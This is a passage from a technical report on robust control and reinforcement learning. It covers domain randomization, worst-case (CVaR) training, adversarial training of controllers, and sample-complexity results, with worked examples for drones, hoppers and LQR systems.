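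How often the simulator redraws the model error affects whether training produces a robust controller. Suppose a controlled system follows x′ = (0.5 + δ)x, where δ is +0.7 or −0.7 with equal probability. If the simulator redraws δ at every step, the average of x² shrinks by a factor of 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.74 per step, and the loop appears stable in training. If δ stays constant, half of the systems multiply x by 1.2 at every step and diverge. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, showed that training with redrawn errors still gives some protection against constant ones. If the loop is stable under redraws of variance α, it tolerates any constant error up to √(a² + α) − |a|, where a is the coefficient without error (0.5 here), so the limit is 0.36. More variance gives more protection, but the limit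 is always less than the size of the redrawn errors. The simulator therefore needs to draw constant defects once per run and gusts at every step.

### Why a high average can include a failing corner

Suppose thrust loss is constant for each drone and uniformly distributed between 0 and 40 per cent across drones. Policy A returns 300 for losses up to 38 per cent but crashes beyond that, returning 0. Policy B returns 280 at every loss. Domain randomization maximizes average return, so it selects A, which averages 285. Under A, one drone in twenty would crash on every flight.

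*An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) made the same point about sharp dips in performance in small regions of the parameter space. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that a policy will perform well if the true parameters lie in the training range, because the objective does not require good performance everywhere in that range.

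Corners, where every parameter is near its worst value, also get rarer as the number of parameters grows. With four independent parameters, the chance that all four fall in their worst tenth is 1 in 10,000. A batch of 8,192 simulated drones, the number Saj and colleagues used, has a 44 per cent chance of containing no such drone.

Training with a random input gain worked on Doyle's system because instability had infinite cost. This gives no protection when a crash carries a fixed penalty or when the training sample includes none of the unstable models.

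### What the theory says for linear systems

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* studies the case in which the ranges come from data. The system is x′ = Ax + Bu + w with the state visible and every entry of A and B unknown. The designer runs N experiments with random commands and fits the entries by least squares. The fit gives an estimate θ̂ and a region that contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ:

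(θ − θ̂)ᵀ N F (θ − θ̂) ≤ 16 (d + ln(2/δ))

F is the Fisher information in one experiment and d is the number of unknown entries. There are three ways to choose the feedback gain. Certainty equivalence treats θ̂ as exact, robust control minimises the largest regret over the region, and domain randomization minimises the average cost under a uniform distribution over that region.

In one of the paper's examples, the system is x′ = ax + u + w with cost x² + 1,000u², and the true a is 1.05. If the estimate is 1.01, the certainty-equivalent gain is 0.042, and the true system then multiplies x by about 1.008 per step and diverges. If the data had placed a between 0.91 and 1.11, the three gains would compare as in the table, which covers three possible systems. The robust gain there minimises the worst-case cost instead of the largest regret.

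| Method | Gain K | Cost at a = 1.01 | Cost at a = 1.05 | Cost at a = 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.042 | 44 | infinite | infinite |
| Domain randomization | 0.140 | 85 | 120 | 349 |
| Robust control | 0.213 | 127 | 155 | 237 |

Domain randomization comes close to the best possible cost of 112 on the true system. At the edge of the range of models, its cost is almost 50% higher than that of robust control.

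The paper bounds how quickly each method's cost approaches the optimum as N grows. In these bounds, which omit constants, H is the cost curvature from the LQG fragility bound, now a matrix, and P is the Riccati solution.

| Method | Excess cost for large N | Experiments needed before the bound holds grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ × max(1, ‖B‖)¹⁶ |
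| Robust control | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

No method that uses such data can beat tr(HF⁻¹)/N, so domain randomization reaches the optimal rate. The bound for robust control is larger by a factor between 1 and d. For example, if HF⁻¹ has eigenvalues 10, 1 and 1, the trace is 12 and d times the norm is 30. The paper does not prove that robust control is this much slower, though its simulations are consistent with that.

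Robust control has the advantage when data are scarce. The number r is how far the true system can move while a controller designed for one model in the neighbourhood still works on all the others. In the example above, r is 0.75, but a general-purpose bound gives 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the actual requirement can be much less strict than the worst case.

The result for domain randomization depends on the sampling distribution. The bound contains a term 2 tr(VH), where V is the covariance of the sampled parameters. Halving the width of every range cuts this term to a quarter. If the designer keeps the ranges fixed as data accumulate, the term does not shrink. Sampling from the confidence region avoids this problem because the region shrinks at the right rate. However, the constants that set the region's size come from the proof and are too large to copy. With one unknown parameter and δ = 0.05, the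 region extends 8.7 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 for an ordinary 95 per cent interval.

The simulations used a system with three weakly coupled states, each growing by 1 per cent per step without control, and were repeated 500 times. Domain randomization and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. On a nonlinear pendulum, a planner that averaged over 15 sampled models also outperformed one that used only the estimated model when there was little data.

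Domain randomization's advantage when data is scarce has so far been observed but not proven. Existing proofs require more data for it than for certainty equivalence. A better proof is hard because, when the distribution of models is wide, the controller with the best average performance might do very badly near the true system and well elsewhere.

### Finding the average-optimal controller

With several models, no known formula gives the best gain, and gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor one. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, proved that it reaches the global optimum of the average over M sampled models if the models are close enough together. Any two may differ by at most

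1 ÷ (500,000 × max(1, ‖B‖) × tr(P)^5.5)

In the one-coordinate LQR example from the start of the report, tr(P) is 1.618 and the permitted difference is 0.00000014, while the uncertainty set runs from 0.6 to 1. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for practical ranges, but the method works on far wider ranges than the theorem covers. In simulations, Fujinami and colleagues found no failure caused by distance between the models, except where no single gain could stabilise them all. For policies with memory, the permitted difference shrinks further as the history gets longer, although a longer history helps one controller stabilise more varied models.

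The M models are only a sample, and the resulting error falls roughly as 1/√M. Drawing new models at every gradient step avoids relying on a fixed sample. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, compared the two approaches on a cart-pole with pole lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 metres, using eight models at a time. Over 1,000 trials, fresh draws gave lower LQR costs and more consistent gains, but took 40.5 seconds instead of 33.1. If a simulator can change its parameters with little computation, there is little reason to train on a fixed sample.

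Gradient steps can also make the controller unstable on some of the models. The algorithm in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* deals with this by leaving unstable models out of the gradient, so a model that the controller never stabilises has no influence on it. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* instead keeps every sampled model stable throughout, under a command u = Kx:

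1. Start from a gain K that stabilises all M models.
2. For each model j, solve two linear equations, one for the future-cost matrix P_j and one for the typical spread of the state, Σ_j.
3. Find the gain K̂ that satisfies Σⱼ [(R + B_jᵀP_jB_j)K̂ + B_jᵀP_jA_j] Σ_j = 0, where the outer sum runs over the models. This is a single linear equation.
4. Move part of the way, to K + α(K̂ − K), with α small enough that every model stays stable, and repeat.

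A suitable α always exists because the eigenvalues of each closed loop change continuously with K. Each of the M closed loops therefore stays stable for any step below some positive limit, and the smallest of these limits is also positive.

With a single coordinate, K̂ is a weighted average of the gains computed for each model separately. For the models a = 1.01 and a = 1.11 from the earlier example and a current gain of size 0.14, the separate gains are 0.08 and 0.29. Their weights are 16 and 84 per cent, because the second model is closer to instability and so has the larger spread and the larger future cost. The average is 0.25. The best gain for the pair is about 0.185, so a full step overshoots, and a partial step is better even where stability does not require it.

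The average cost falls at every step if the cost is smooth on the set of gains the method visits and α is below a limit set by that smoothness. The gains then approach points where the gradient is zero. If the cost also satisfies *gradient dominance*, meaning that the excess cost is at most a constant times the squared gradient, any such point is the global optimum and the excess cost shrinks by a constant factor per step. Fujinami and colleagues' closeness condition is one way to ensure gradient dominance. In a test on 50 pendulums with mass and length up to 25 per cent off nominal, the method took a nearly straight path to the optimum from one starting gain. From another, close to the edge of stability, it first moved away from the edge. Stability is guaranteed only for the sampled models, so a designer should test the final gain on newly sampled ones.

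### Training on the worst fraction

When a policy fails in one part of the model range, the classic remedy is to maximise CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction ε of cases. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) did this by changing one step of the standard algorithm. Each update drew 240 models, ran the policy once on each, and passed only the runs with the lowest returns to the gradient step. The first 100 updates used all the runs, because training on failures from the beginning was unstable, and the next 100 used only the worst fraction ε.

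The test used a simulated one-legged hopping robot with uncertain torso mass, friction, joint damping and inertia. The table shows returns over a grid of models.

| Runs used for training | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model only | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
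| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Randomization alone nearly doubled the mean. Training on the worst tenth then lowered the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Mild settings did not help, and training on the worst half produced lower percentiles than plain averaging. Even with the best setting, the 5th percentile was only about half the mean, so the policy still failed on some models.

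Training on only the worst runs takes more data. At ε = 0.1, only 24 of the 240 runs contribute to each update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses this as an effective sample size of εN, so matching the precision of the full batch takes about 2,400 runs. *EPOpt* also ranks models by a single run each, so its worst tenth includes some unlucky runs on models where the policy usually does well. Ranking the models reliably takes several runs on each, which multiplies the number of runs again.

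*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes two further problems. The policy never trains on its best runs, which is called "blindness to success". The gradient can also vanish when many runs have the same return, because the method weights each bad run by how far its return falls below the cut-off. If the worst tenth of runs all crash immediately and score 0, the cut-off and all the weights are 0.

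Newer methods try to waste less:

- *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but limits the return it can contribute. If the cap c sits exactly at the cut-off, the capped average equals ε × CVaR + (1 − ε) × c, so raising it raises CVaR.
- *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a generative model of the policy's runs and steers it towards low returns, so that it produces bad runs directly. The result is only as good as the generated runs.
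- Fujinami and colleagues replace the average cost with (1/t) ln E[exp(tJ)], which weights each model by exp(tJ). With costs of 1, 2 and 4 and t = 1, the weights are 4, 11 and 84 per cent. A small t gives the average and a large t the worst case. The method converged in simulation without a proof. It discards nothing, but those three models are worth only about 1.4 equally weighted ones, so the sampling penalty is still there.

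With a simulator, a simpler option is to sample difficult parameter values more often and correct for the changed probabilities. This helps when the designer knows roughly which values are difficult.

### Widening the ranges during training

Training on a wide range of models from the start can prevent learning, because an untrained policy fails on almost all of them and the returns carry little information. Automatic widening instead starts with a narrow range around the nominal model. The simplest version alternates between training the policy and testing it at the limits of each parameter's range, moving a limit outwards if the policy succeeds there and inwards if it fails.

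The tests require more simulation. With four parameters there are eight limits, and 240 runs at each add up to 1,920, or eight training batches of the size used in *EPOpt*. The designer also has to choose the threshold for success, and a lower one produces a wider parameter range but a sloppier policy.

*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares hand-set uniform ranges with DORAEMON, a method that maximises the entropy, or spread, of the sampling distribution while keeping the policy's success rate above a set level. For independent uniform ranges, entropy is the sum of the logarithms of their widths, so doubling the range of a harmless sensor offset raises entropy as much as doubling the range of thrust loss. A large final entropy may therefore come mostly from unimportant parameters, so the designer should check the range of each important one.

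*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) learns the shape of the training distribution with a flexible neural network, so the training region need not be a box. The outer limits can then be extreme. For a simulated quadcopter, they allow the mass to vary by a factor of 2,000, which is too wide for a fixed uniform distribution to be sensible. The paper sets each success threshold below the best return achieved without randomization.

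When a system has several kinds of uncertainty, the designer can also introduce them one after another during training. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) does this while drawing random parameters in every run.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

Data from recorded runs can replace a guessed distribution of model parameters. Rajeswaran and colleagues alternate between training the policy and refitting the distribution. To refit it, they run the current policy on the target machine, draw many candidate parameter values, weight each by how probable it makes the recorded run, and fit a new distribution to the weighted values.

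Suppose one of a drone's propellers has lost 0, 20 or 40 per cent of its thrust, with equal probability. At the nominal hover command, these losses produce downward accelerations of 0, 0.49 and 0.98 metres per second squared. If the measured acceleration is 0.6, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the probabilities become 9, 62 and 30 per cent. Training should now concentrate on the two cases with thrust loss but still include the case without it.

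In the test, the target was another simulated hopper, with parameters far from the centre of the initial distribution. Five runs on the target were enough to learn a policy that hopped without falling, and eleven were enough for a good one, whereas learning from scratch on the target took more than 20,000. However, the simulator already had the right equations, and only the mass and friction were unknown.

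The search over candidates becomes computationally demanding as parameters are added. It can also fail if the initial distribution gives almost no weight to the true parameter values, because few candidates then come close to them. As with any estimator, wrong equations lead to wrong parameter values, and here more data also narrow the fitted range around those values. The fitted range should therefore not shrink to a single point.

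Randomizing one parameter can also protect against errors in another. When Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 and varied only friction, damping and inertia, the policy still worked across a wide range of masses, though the range was narrower than when they varied mass in training.

### Choosing the ranges

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first measuring what can be measured, then randomizing only what remains uncertain. If a scale gives a drone's mass to a tenth of a gram, randomizing the mass over a 25 per cent range makes sense only if the drone will carry payloads.

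Parameters that are physically linked need to be drawn together. Drawing mass and rotational inertia independently can produce a drone that is 25 per cent heavier and 25 per cent easier to turn, which makes training harder without representing any likely machine. A better method is to draw the payload and compute both values from it.

The shape of the distribution determines how often the policy trains near the limits of the range. *EPOpt* drew the hopper's mass from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, truncated at 3 and 9. Only 2.6 per cent of those draws are above 8.5, compared with 8.3 per cent for a uniform distribution over the same range. A normal distribution suits a well-measured parameter, while a uniform one is better when values near the limits are as likely as those in the middle.

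Before randomizing the model, the designer should train one policy on the nominal model and a separate policy on each of a few extreme models. Their returns show what is achievable and make the symptoms below easier to interpret.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| On the nominal model, the policy is much slower or more timid than the specialist | Ranges too wide, or no memory | Halve the ranges and retrain, then try the full ranges with memory |
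| Returns stay low on every model from the start | Ranges too wide for an untrained policy, or a model that no policy can control | See whether the specialists learned the extreme models; if so, widen in stages |
| Returns fall sharply just beyond a limit | Range too narrow | Test 10 to 20 per cent outside every limit |
| The average keeps rising but the lowest tenth does not | The policy is sacrificing a corner | Plot the return against each parameter, then against pairs |

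Before narrowing the ranges to fix an overly cautious policy, the designer should run the specialists on each other's models, as in the earlier test of whether memory is worth adding. If the specialists do badly, narrower ranges would only hide the need for memory. If they do well and the randomized policy is still slow, the ranges probably include models that match no real machine, and training on those models makes the policy too cautious.

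## Training against an adversary

Domain randomization samples models at random, so it encounters bad ones only by chance. Adversarial training searches for models on which the controller performs badly, using a second policy, the *adversary*, to change the simulated conditions. The adversary receives the negative of the controller's reward, so the two policies play a zero-sum game. The adversary corresponds to nature in the max–min problem.

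### Two policies trained in turn

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed the best-known version, RARL, which treats modelling errors as extra forces. For example, a propeller that has lost 40 per cent of its thrust affects the height of a hovering 31.5-gram drone in the same way as a constant downward force of about 0.03 newtons, a tenth of the drone's weight.

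1. Choose where the adversary's forces act, cap their size, and give both policies random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run both policies together in the simulator, and update the controller for a set number of rounds to raise the return.
3. Hold the controller fixed, run both again, and update the adversary to lower the return.
4. Repeat from step 2 until neither improves, then discard the adversary.

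Each update is an ordinary policy gradient step, because the opponent is held fixed during the update and acts as part of the environment. The cap on the adversary's strength sets how cautious the controller becomes. A cap of zero gives ordinary training, and larger caps train the controller to do well in worse cases.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated systems. In one, the adversary pushed on the foot of a one-legged hopper, and in another, on both feet of a two-legged walker. The researchers trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, and on four of the tasks RARL had a higher average return than ordinary training even with no adversary present. The two methods' best policies were closer in return. RARL's best scored 5,854 on the walker, against 5,418 for ordinary training, but 3,590 on the hopper, against 3,614. The RARL policies also kept more of their return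 when the mass or friction in testing differed from the single value used in training.

The one-coordinate LQR example shows how strong the adversary should be. Let the adversary add a force d to the position, and charge it λd² instead of capping the force. This version has an exact solution. With c = 1 − 1/λ, the controller's best gain is

K = X/(1 + cX), where X = (1 + √(1 + 4/c))/2

The table gives each gain's average return without the adversary, on the healthy machine (B = 1) and the weakest one (B = 0.6).

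| Price of force λ | Gain K | Return at B = 1 | Return at B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | −1.62 | −2.29 |
| 10 | 0.667 | −1.63 | −2.26 |
| 4 | 0.758 | −1.67 | −2.24 |
| 2.2 | 0.943 | −1.90 | −2.33 |

At λ = 4, the game gives almost the same controller as designing directly for the weakest machine, although the game does not explicitly model variation in B. At λ = 2.2, the adversary's forces are penalized so lightly that the controller does worse than the nominal one even on the weakest machine. Below λ = 2, the adversary can raise the cost without limit, whatever the controller does.

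### What the adversary controls

The adversary can also interfere with the controller's commands. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes two versions. In one, the adversary's command occasionally replaces the controller's. In the other, the machine always executes a mixture of the two, such as 90 per cent of the controller's command and 10 per cent of the adversary's. Both versions model actuator faults better than they model a payload or a gust of wind.

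A parameter adversary chooses the mass, friction or thrust loss directly, so each of its choices describes a machine that could exist. M2TD3 (Tanabe et al., 2022) trains a critic that predicts the return from the state, the action and the parameters. The adversary shifts the parameters to lower the predicted return, and the controller shifts its action to raise it.

Other adversaries corrupt the sensor readings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the agent and the adversary, as RARL does, and finds that a recurrent policy withstands such attacks better. This makes sense because false readings make the problem partially observable even when the sensors cover the whole state.

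*Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) studies an adversary that chooses the distribution of the hidden starting state once, before the run. Ahuja tested this in the game Battleship, where the hidden state is the layout of the ships. Training on shifted layouts cut the average performance gap between spread-out and uniformly random layouts from 10.3 shots to 3.1, with the same amount of training.

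How often the adversary can change its choice matters most for a controller with memory. An adversary that acts through forces or commands can change them at every step, so it represents changing uncertainty, and training against it does little to teach the controller to identify a bent blade. An adversary that sets the hidden parameters once per run represents fixed uncertainty, so the controller can earn more reward by identifying them.

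### How the game goes wrong

Training against an adversary can cycle. In the earlier example of a single decision, actions a and b give a return of 300 with probabilities p and 1 − p. If p is 0.9, the controller learns to play a, for an expected return of 270. The adversary then lowers p to 0.1 and the expected return falls to 30, so the controller switches to b, and the adversary raises p again. The expected return swings between 270 and 30 indefinitely, although choosing by coin flip would keep it at 150 whatever the adversary did. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that RARL can be unstable even on linear systems with quadratic cost.

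One remedy is to train against several adversaries together. When p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 are both present, neither action scores higher, so training does not push the controller to switch. Another is to make the controller's gradient account for the adversary's reply, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) does. Always playing a then scores 30 instead of 270, and the gradient points towards the coin flip.

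An adversary can be too strong for learning to start. If it knocks over an untrained walker in every run, all the returns are equally bad and the gradient gives no information about how to improve. The remedies are to cap the force at a lower level or to use a *curriculum*, which strengthens the adversary in stages. Wu and colleagues ran one curriculum method, CAT, with an attack that began growing 20 per cent of the way through training and stopped growing at 80 per cent. QARL starts with a nearly random adversary and gradually lets it optimise more sharply. The Stackelberg method also weakens its adversary at first.

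The adversary also learns by gradient steps, and it can settle on a weak attack. The controller then learns to resist that attack and earns a high training return, but it may still fail against stronger attacks. Freezing the controller and training a new adversary against it from scratch can reveal this problem. Training several adversaries from different starting weights makes the problem less likely. Adding random noise to the gradient steps, as MixedNE-LD does, also helps because the noise can move the adversary away from a poor solution. A third option is to replace the adversary's gradient steps with a search over the whole uncertainty set.

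An adversary that can push in a new direction at every step is more dangerous than any constant fault, so the controller becomes too cautious and gives up performance to guard against conditions that cannot occur. Lowering the cap on the adversary's force helps, but it may leave real faults uncovered. At twice the hover thrust, the damaged propeller reduces the drone's thrust by 0.06 newtons, so a cap set for hover would be too low. Making the adversary choose physical parameters once per run prevents it from changing the fault at every step, and limiting how far its choices may depart from the nominal model also reduces the excess caution.

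### Solving ordinary problems in sequence

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) presents incremental worst-case search (IWOCS), a method that avoids training two opponents together. When the state is visible and the set of models is (s, a)-rectangular, the best robust value equals the optimal return on the hardest model, so IWOCS can solve the robust problem by finding that model and solving it.

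1. Train an ordinary policy on the nominal model, and keep its values Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s.
2. Score each action by its lowest Q over all the models collected so far. The candidate policy takes the action with the highest score.
3. Search the uncertainty set for the model on which the candidate has the lowest return.
4. If that return matches the candidate's score at the start, stop. Otherwise train an ordinary policy on the new model, add its Q to the collection and go back to step 2.

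The scores can only fall as models accumulate, so the procedure converges, though not always to the robust value. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action is good and the other is bad, but the designer does not know which. An agent that knew would earn 4.74, or 3.84 if it made a single mistake at the start. With both models in the collection, each action scores 3.84, because each is the mistake in one of the models. IWOCS picks one action and earns 0 on the model where that action is bad, while a coin flip would earn 2.37. The search then returns a model that is already in the collection, so the policy stops improving. The uncertainty set in this example is not (s, a)-rectangular, and neither are sets of masses and friction coefficients.

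For continuous control, Zouitine and colleagues train each ordinary policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards random actions. They use each model's Q-function only in states similar to those in its training data. Where no Q-function applies, they use a policy trained with domain randomization. They search for the worst model with an evolutionary algorithm, or with a grid search in the IWOCS* variant.

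The comparison covered 11 tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, each with two or three uncertain parameters. All methods trained for the same number of simulated steps, 4 or 5 million, which IWOCS had to divide among its policies. In the table, 0 is the worst-case return of a policy trained only on the nominal model and 1 is that of M2TD3.

| Task (uncertain parameters) | RARL | Domain randomization | IWOCS* | IWOCS |
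|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 6.52 | 6.34 |
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Walker (3) | −0.10 | 0.65 | 2.33 | 2.10 |
| Half-cheetah (3) | −0.13 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Ant (2) | −1.32 | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 2.04 | 1.88 |

The two hopper tasks account for most of the lead. Without them, the averages fall to 1.22 for IWOCS* and 1.08 for IWOCS, close to M2TD3. IWOCS* still beat every other method on 7 of the 11 tasks. RARL did no better on average than nominal training, perhaps because its adversary applied forces while the test varied parameters.

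IWOCS did badly on the four-legged ant. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty set is too wide. Its worst model has almost no mass or friction, so the ant moves chaotically and produces misleading data. An ordinary policy trained on an almost uncontrollable model adds nothing useful to the collection of policies, so such models should be removed from the uncertainty set first.

IWOCS also assumes a policy without memory that sees the whole state. For the system with an unknown command sign, the solutions for each sign do not include the test that identifies the sign.

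### An adversary that chooses a temperature

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, replace the attacking policy with the dual formula for a KL ball. The formula gives the worst-case value of the next state once the temperature is known. The best temperature differs for every state and action, and searching for it each time is slow, so a small network learns to predict it. The method, RAPO, also keeps an *ensemble*, a set of K simulators with different masses, friction or other parameters. The loop is:

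1. Run the policy in the nominal simulator and record the states and actions.
2. For each recorded state and action, compute next states under models drawn from the ensemble, and let the critic estimate their values.
3. Predict the temperature, and correct it if the reweighted distribution exceeds the KL radius. Combine the values into one pessimistic estimate, and train the critic towards it.
4. Update the policy with PPO.
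5. Score each model by the average value h of its next states, and set its probability in step 2 proportional to its original probability times exp(−βh).

A second KL limit determines β. If four equally likely models score 90, 80, 70 and 40, a limit of 0.1 gives a β of 0.0225 and changes their probabilities to 14, 18, 23 and 45 per cent. Training then focuses most on the worst model but continues on the others.

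The simplest alternative, taking the lowest of m sampled values, corresponds to a KL divergence of ln m, or 2.8 for 16 samples, which is far larger than the usual radius and would make the policy much too cautious. Errors in the predicted temperature matter little, because the error in the worst-case value grows only with their square. A bound on the method's total error has a term that shrinks as 1/√K. Performance on a simulated ant rose from 0.50 with 4 models to 0.62 with 16, and did not improve further with 32.

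The hardest task was controlling a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable. Training used loads up to 0.25 kilograms and cables up to 0.5 metres. The harder test used a load of 0.5 kilograms on a one-metre cable, with random forces twice as large.

| Method | Crashes in harder test | Error in harder test (cm) | Error in training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, nominal training | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |
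| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst runs) | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |

RAPO lost almost no accuracy in the training range. The errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed often look more accurate than they were. Kim and Sreenath report crash rates from 20 episodes, and a method with no crashes in 20 flights could still have a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent. On a simulated walker, removing either the temperature network or the reweighting lowered performance outside the training range, and removing both lowered it most. RAPO needs more computation per step than PPO because it simulates every model in the ensemble.

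The KL theory does not fully cover the quadrotor test. Kim and Sreenath point out that sensor noise makes the problem a POMDP, whereas their formula assumes that the critic receives the true state. RAPO also chooses a new mixture of models at each step, so its pessimistic estimate treats a constant load as if it could change between steps.

### An adversary that eases off

RACER, a method by Wu and colleagues, discourages the adversary from keeping the controller in hopeless states. It changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) measures how close the machine is to failure. For the walker, R grows when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans, or moves too fast. The adversary therefore loses reward when the walker is about to fall, so it learns to attack while the walker can still recover. When Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of R, so that attacks intensified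 near failure, training became much less stable.

RACER also changes the critics. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Under attack the two estimates can differ widely, and the lower one is then too low. For example, if they are 100 and 60, training uses 60. RACER adds a penalty to the critics' loss, equal to λ times the squared difference between the estimates, divided by four times their typical size.

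After training, Wu and colleagues froze each controller and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows the mean return and standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
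| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest mean on every task, but five seeds are too few to be sure of the ranking. It led QARL by 46 points on the walker, with a standard error of about 30, and by 45 points on the hopper, with a standard error of about 120.

The evidence for the critic penalty is weaker. The recommended λ of 0.0001 is so small that the penalty can hardly affect the critics. With critic estimates of 100 and 60 and a target of 80, for example, it adds 0.0005 to a loss of 800. This λ scored highest on all four tasks, but a penalty ten times stronger scored below no penalty on all four, and one a hundred times stronger scored above no penalty. A real effect would probably vary more smoothly with λ. The change to the adversary's reward has a clearer rationale, although the designer must choose the failure thresholds for each machine.

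### How much data robust learning needs

None of these methods has a bound on how much training it needs. Such bounds exist for simpler problems with finitely many states, where the learner estimates the nominal model from samples and then solves the robust Bellman equation. The *sample complexity* is the number of simulated steps that guarantees, with high probability, a policy whose optimality gap is at most ε. Most results assume a *generative model*, a simulator that the learner can set to any state and action.

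In *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) proved a sample complexity bound proportional to S × A × H⁵ for S states, A actions and runs of H steps. It holds for total variation, chi-square (another measure of the difference between distributions), KL and Wasserstein sets. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and Si (2025) compare the rates for discounted problems. The last column of the table uses 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 1, and leaves out constants and logarithms. The *mixing time* t, which is 5 here, is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters.

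| Problem | Samples grow with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10¹⁰ |
| Ordinary, known to mix quickly | SAt/((1 − γ)²ε²) | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Robust, KL set | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 10¹² |
| Robust, KL set, known to mix quickly | SAt²/((1 − γ)²ε²) | 2.5 × 10⁹ |

The upper bound for robust learning is 100 times larger than for ordinary learning in the general case, and 5 times larger when the system mixes quickly. The true gap may be smaller, since these are only bounds, and for some other shapes of uncertainty set, robust learning has the same rate as ordinary learning. The robust result for fast-mixing systems holds only if the uncertainty set's radius is small enough, because a larger set can include a model that never mixes.

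Chen and colleagues also gave the first finite-sample guarantee for the robust average reward per step, under the same conditions. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* weakens the mixing condition. Its algorithm takes n samples of each state-action pair and solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/√n, which is 0.99 when n = 10,000. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives near-optimal rates for s-rectangular sets, but learning without a generative model remains open for these sets.

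A learner that can only run episodes in one training environment has a harder task, because the worst-case model may lead to states that training rarely visits. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *ORVIT*, address this by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions. For chi-square sets, their sample complexity matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. For KL sets, it contains an extra factor of exp(2H²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for five-step episodes. Their lower bound has no such factor, so the problem may be much easier than the guarantee suggests. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives a guarantee that depends on the complexity of the learner's value functions instead of the number of states and actions, as continuous systems require.

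### What carries over to hidden states

Very little of this extends to partial observation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even ordinary learning in a general POMDP needs exponentially many samples, so the theory covers only special classes of POMDPs.

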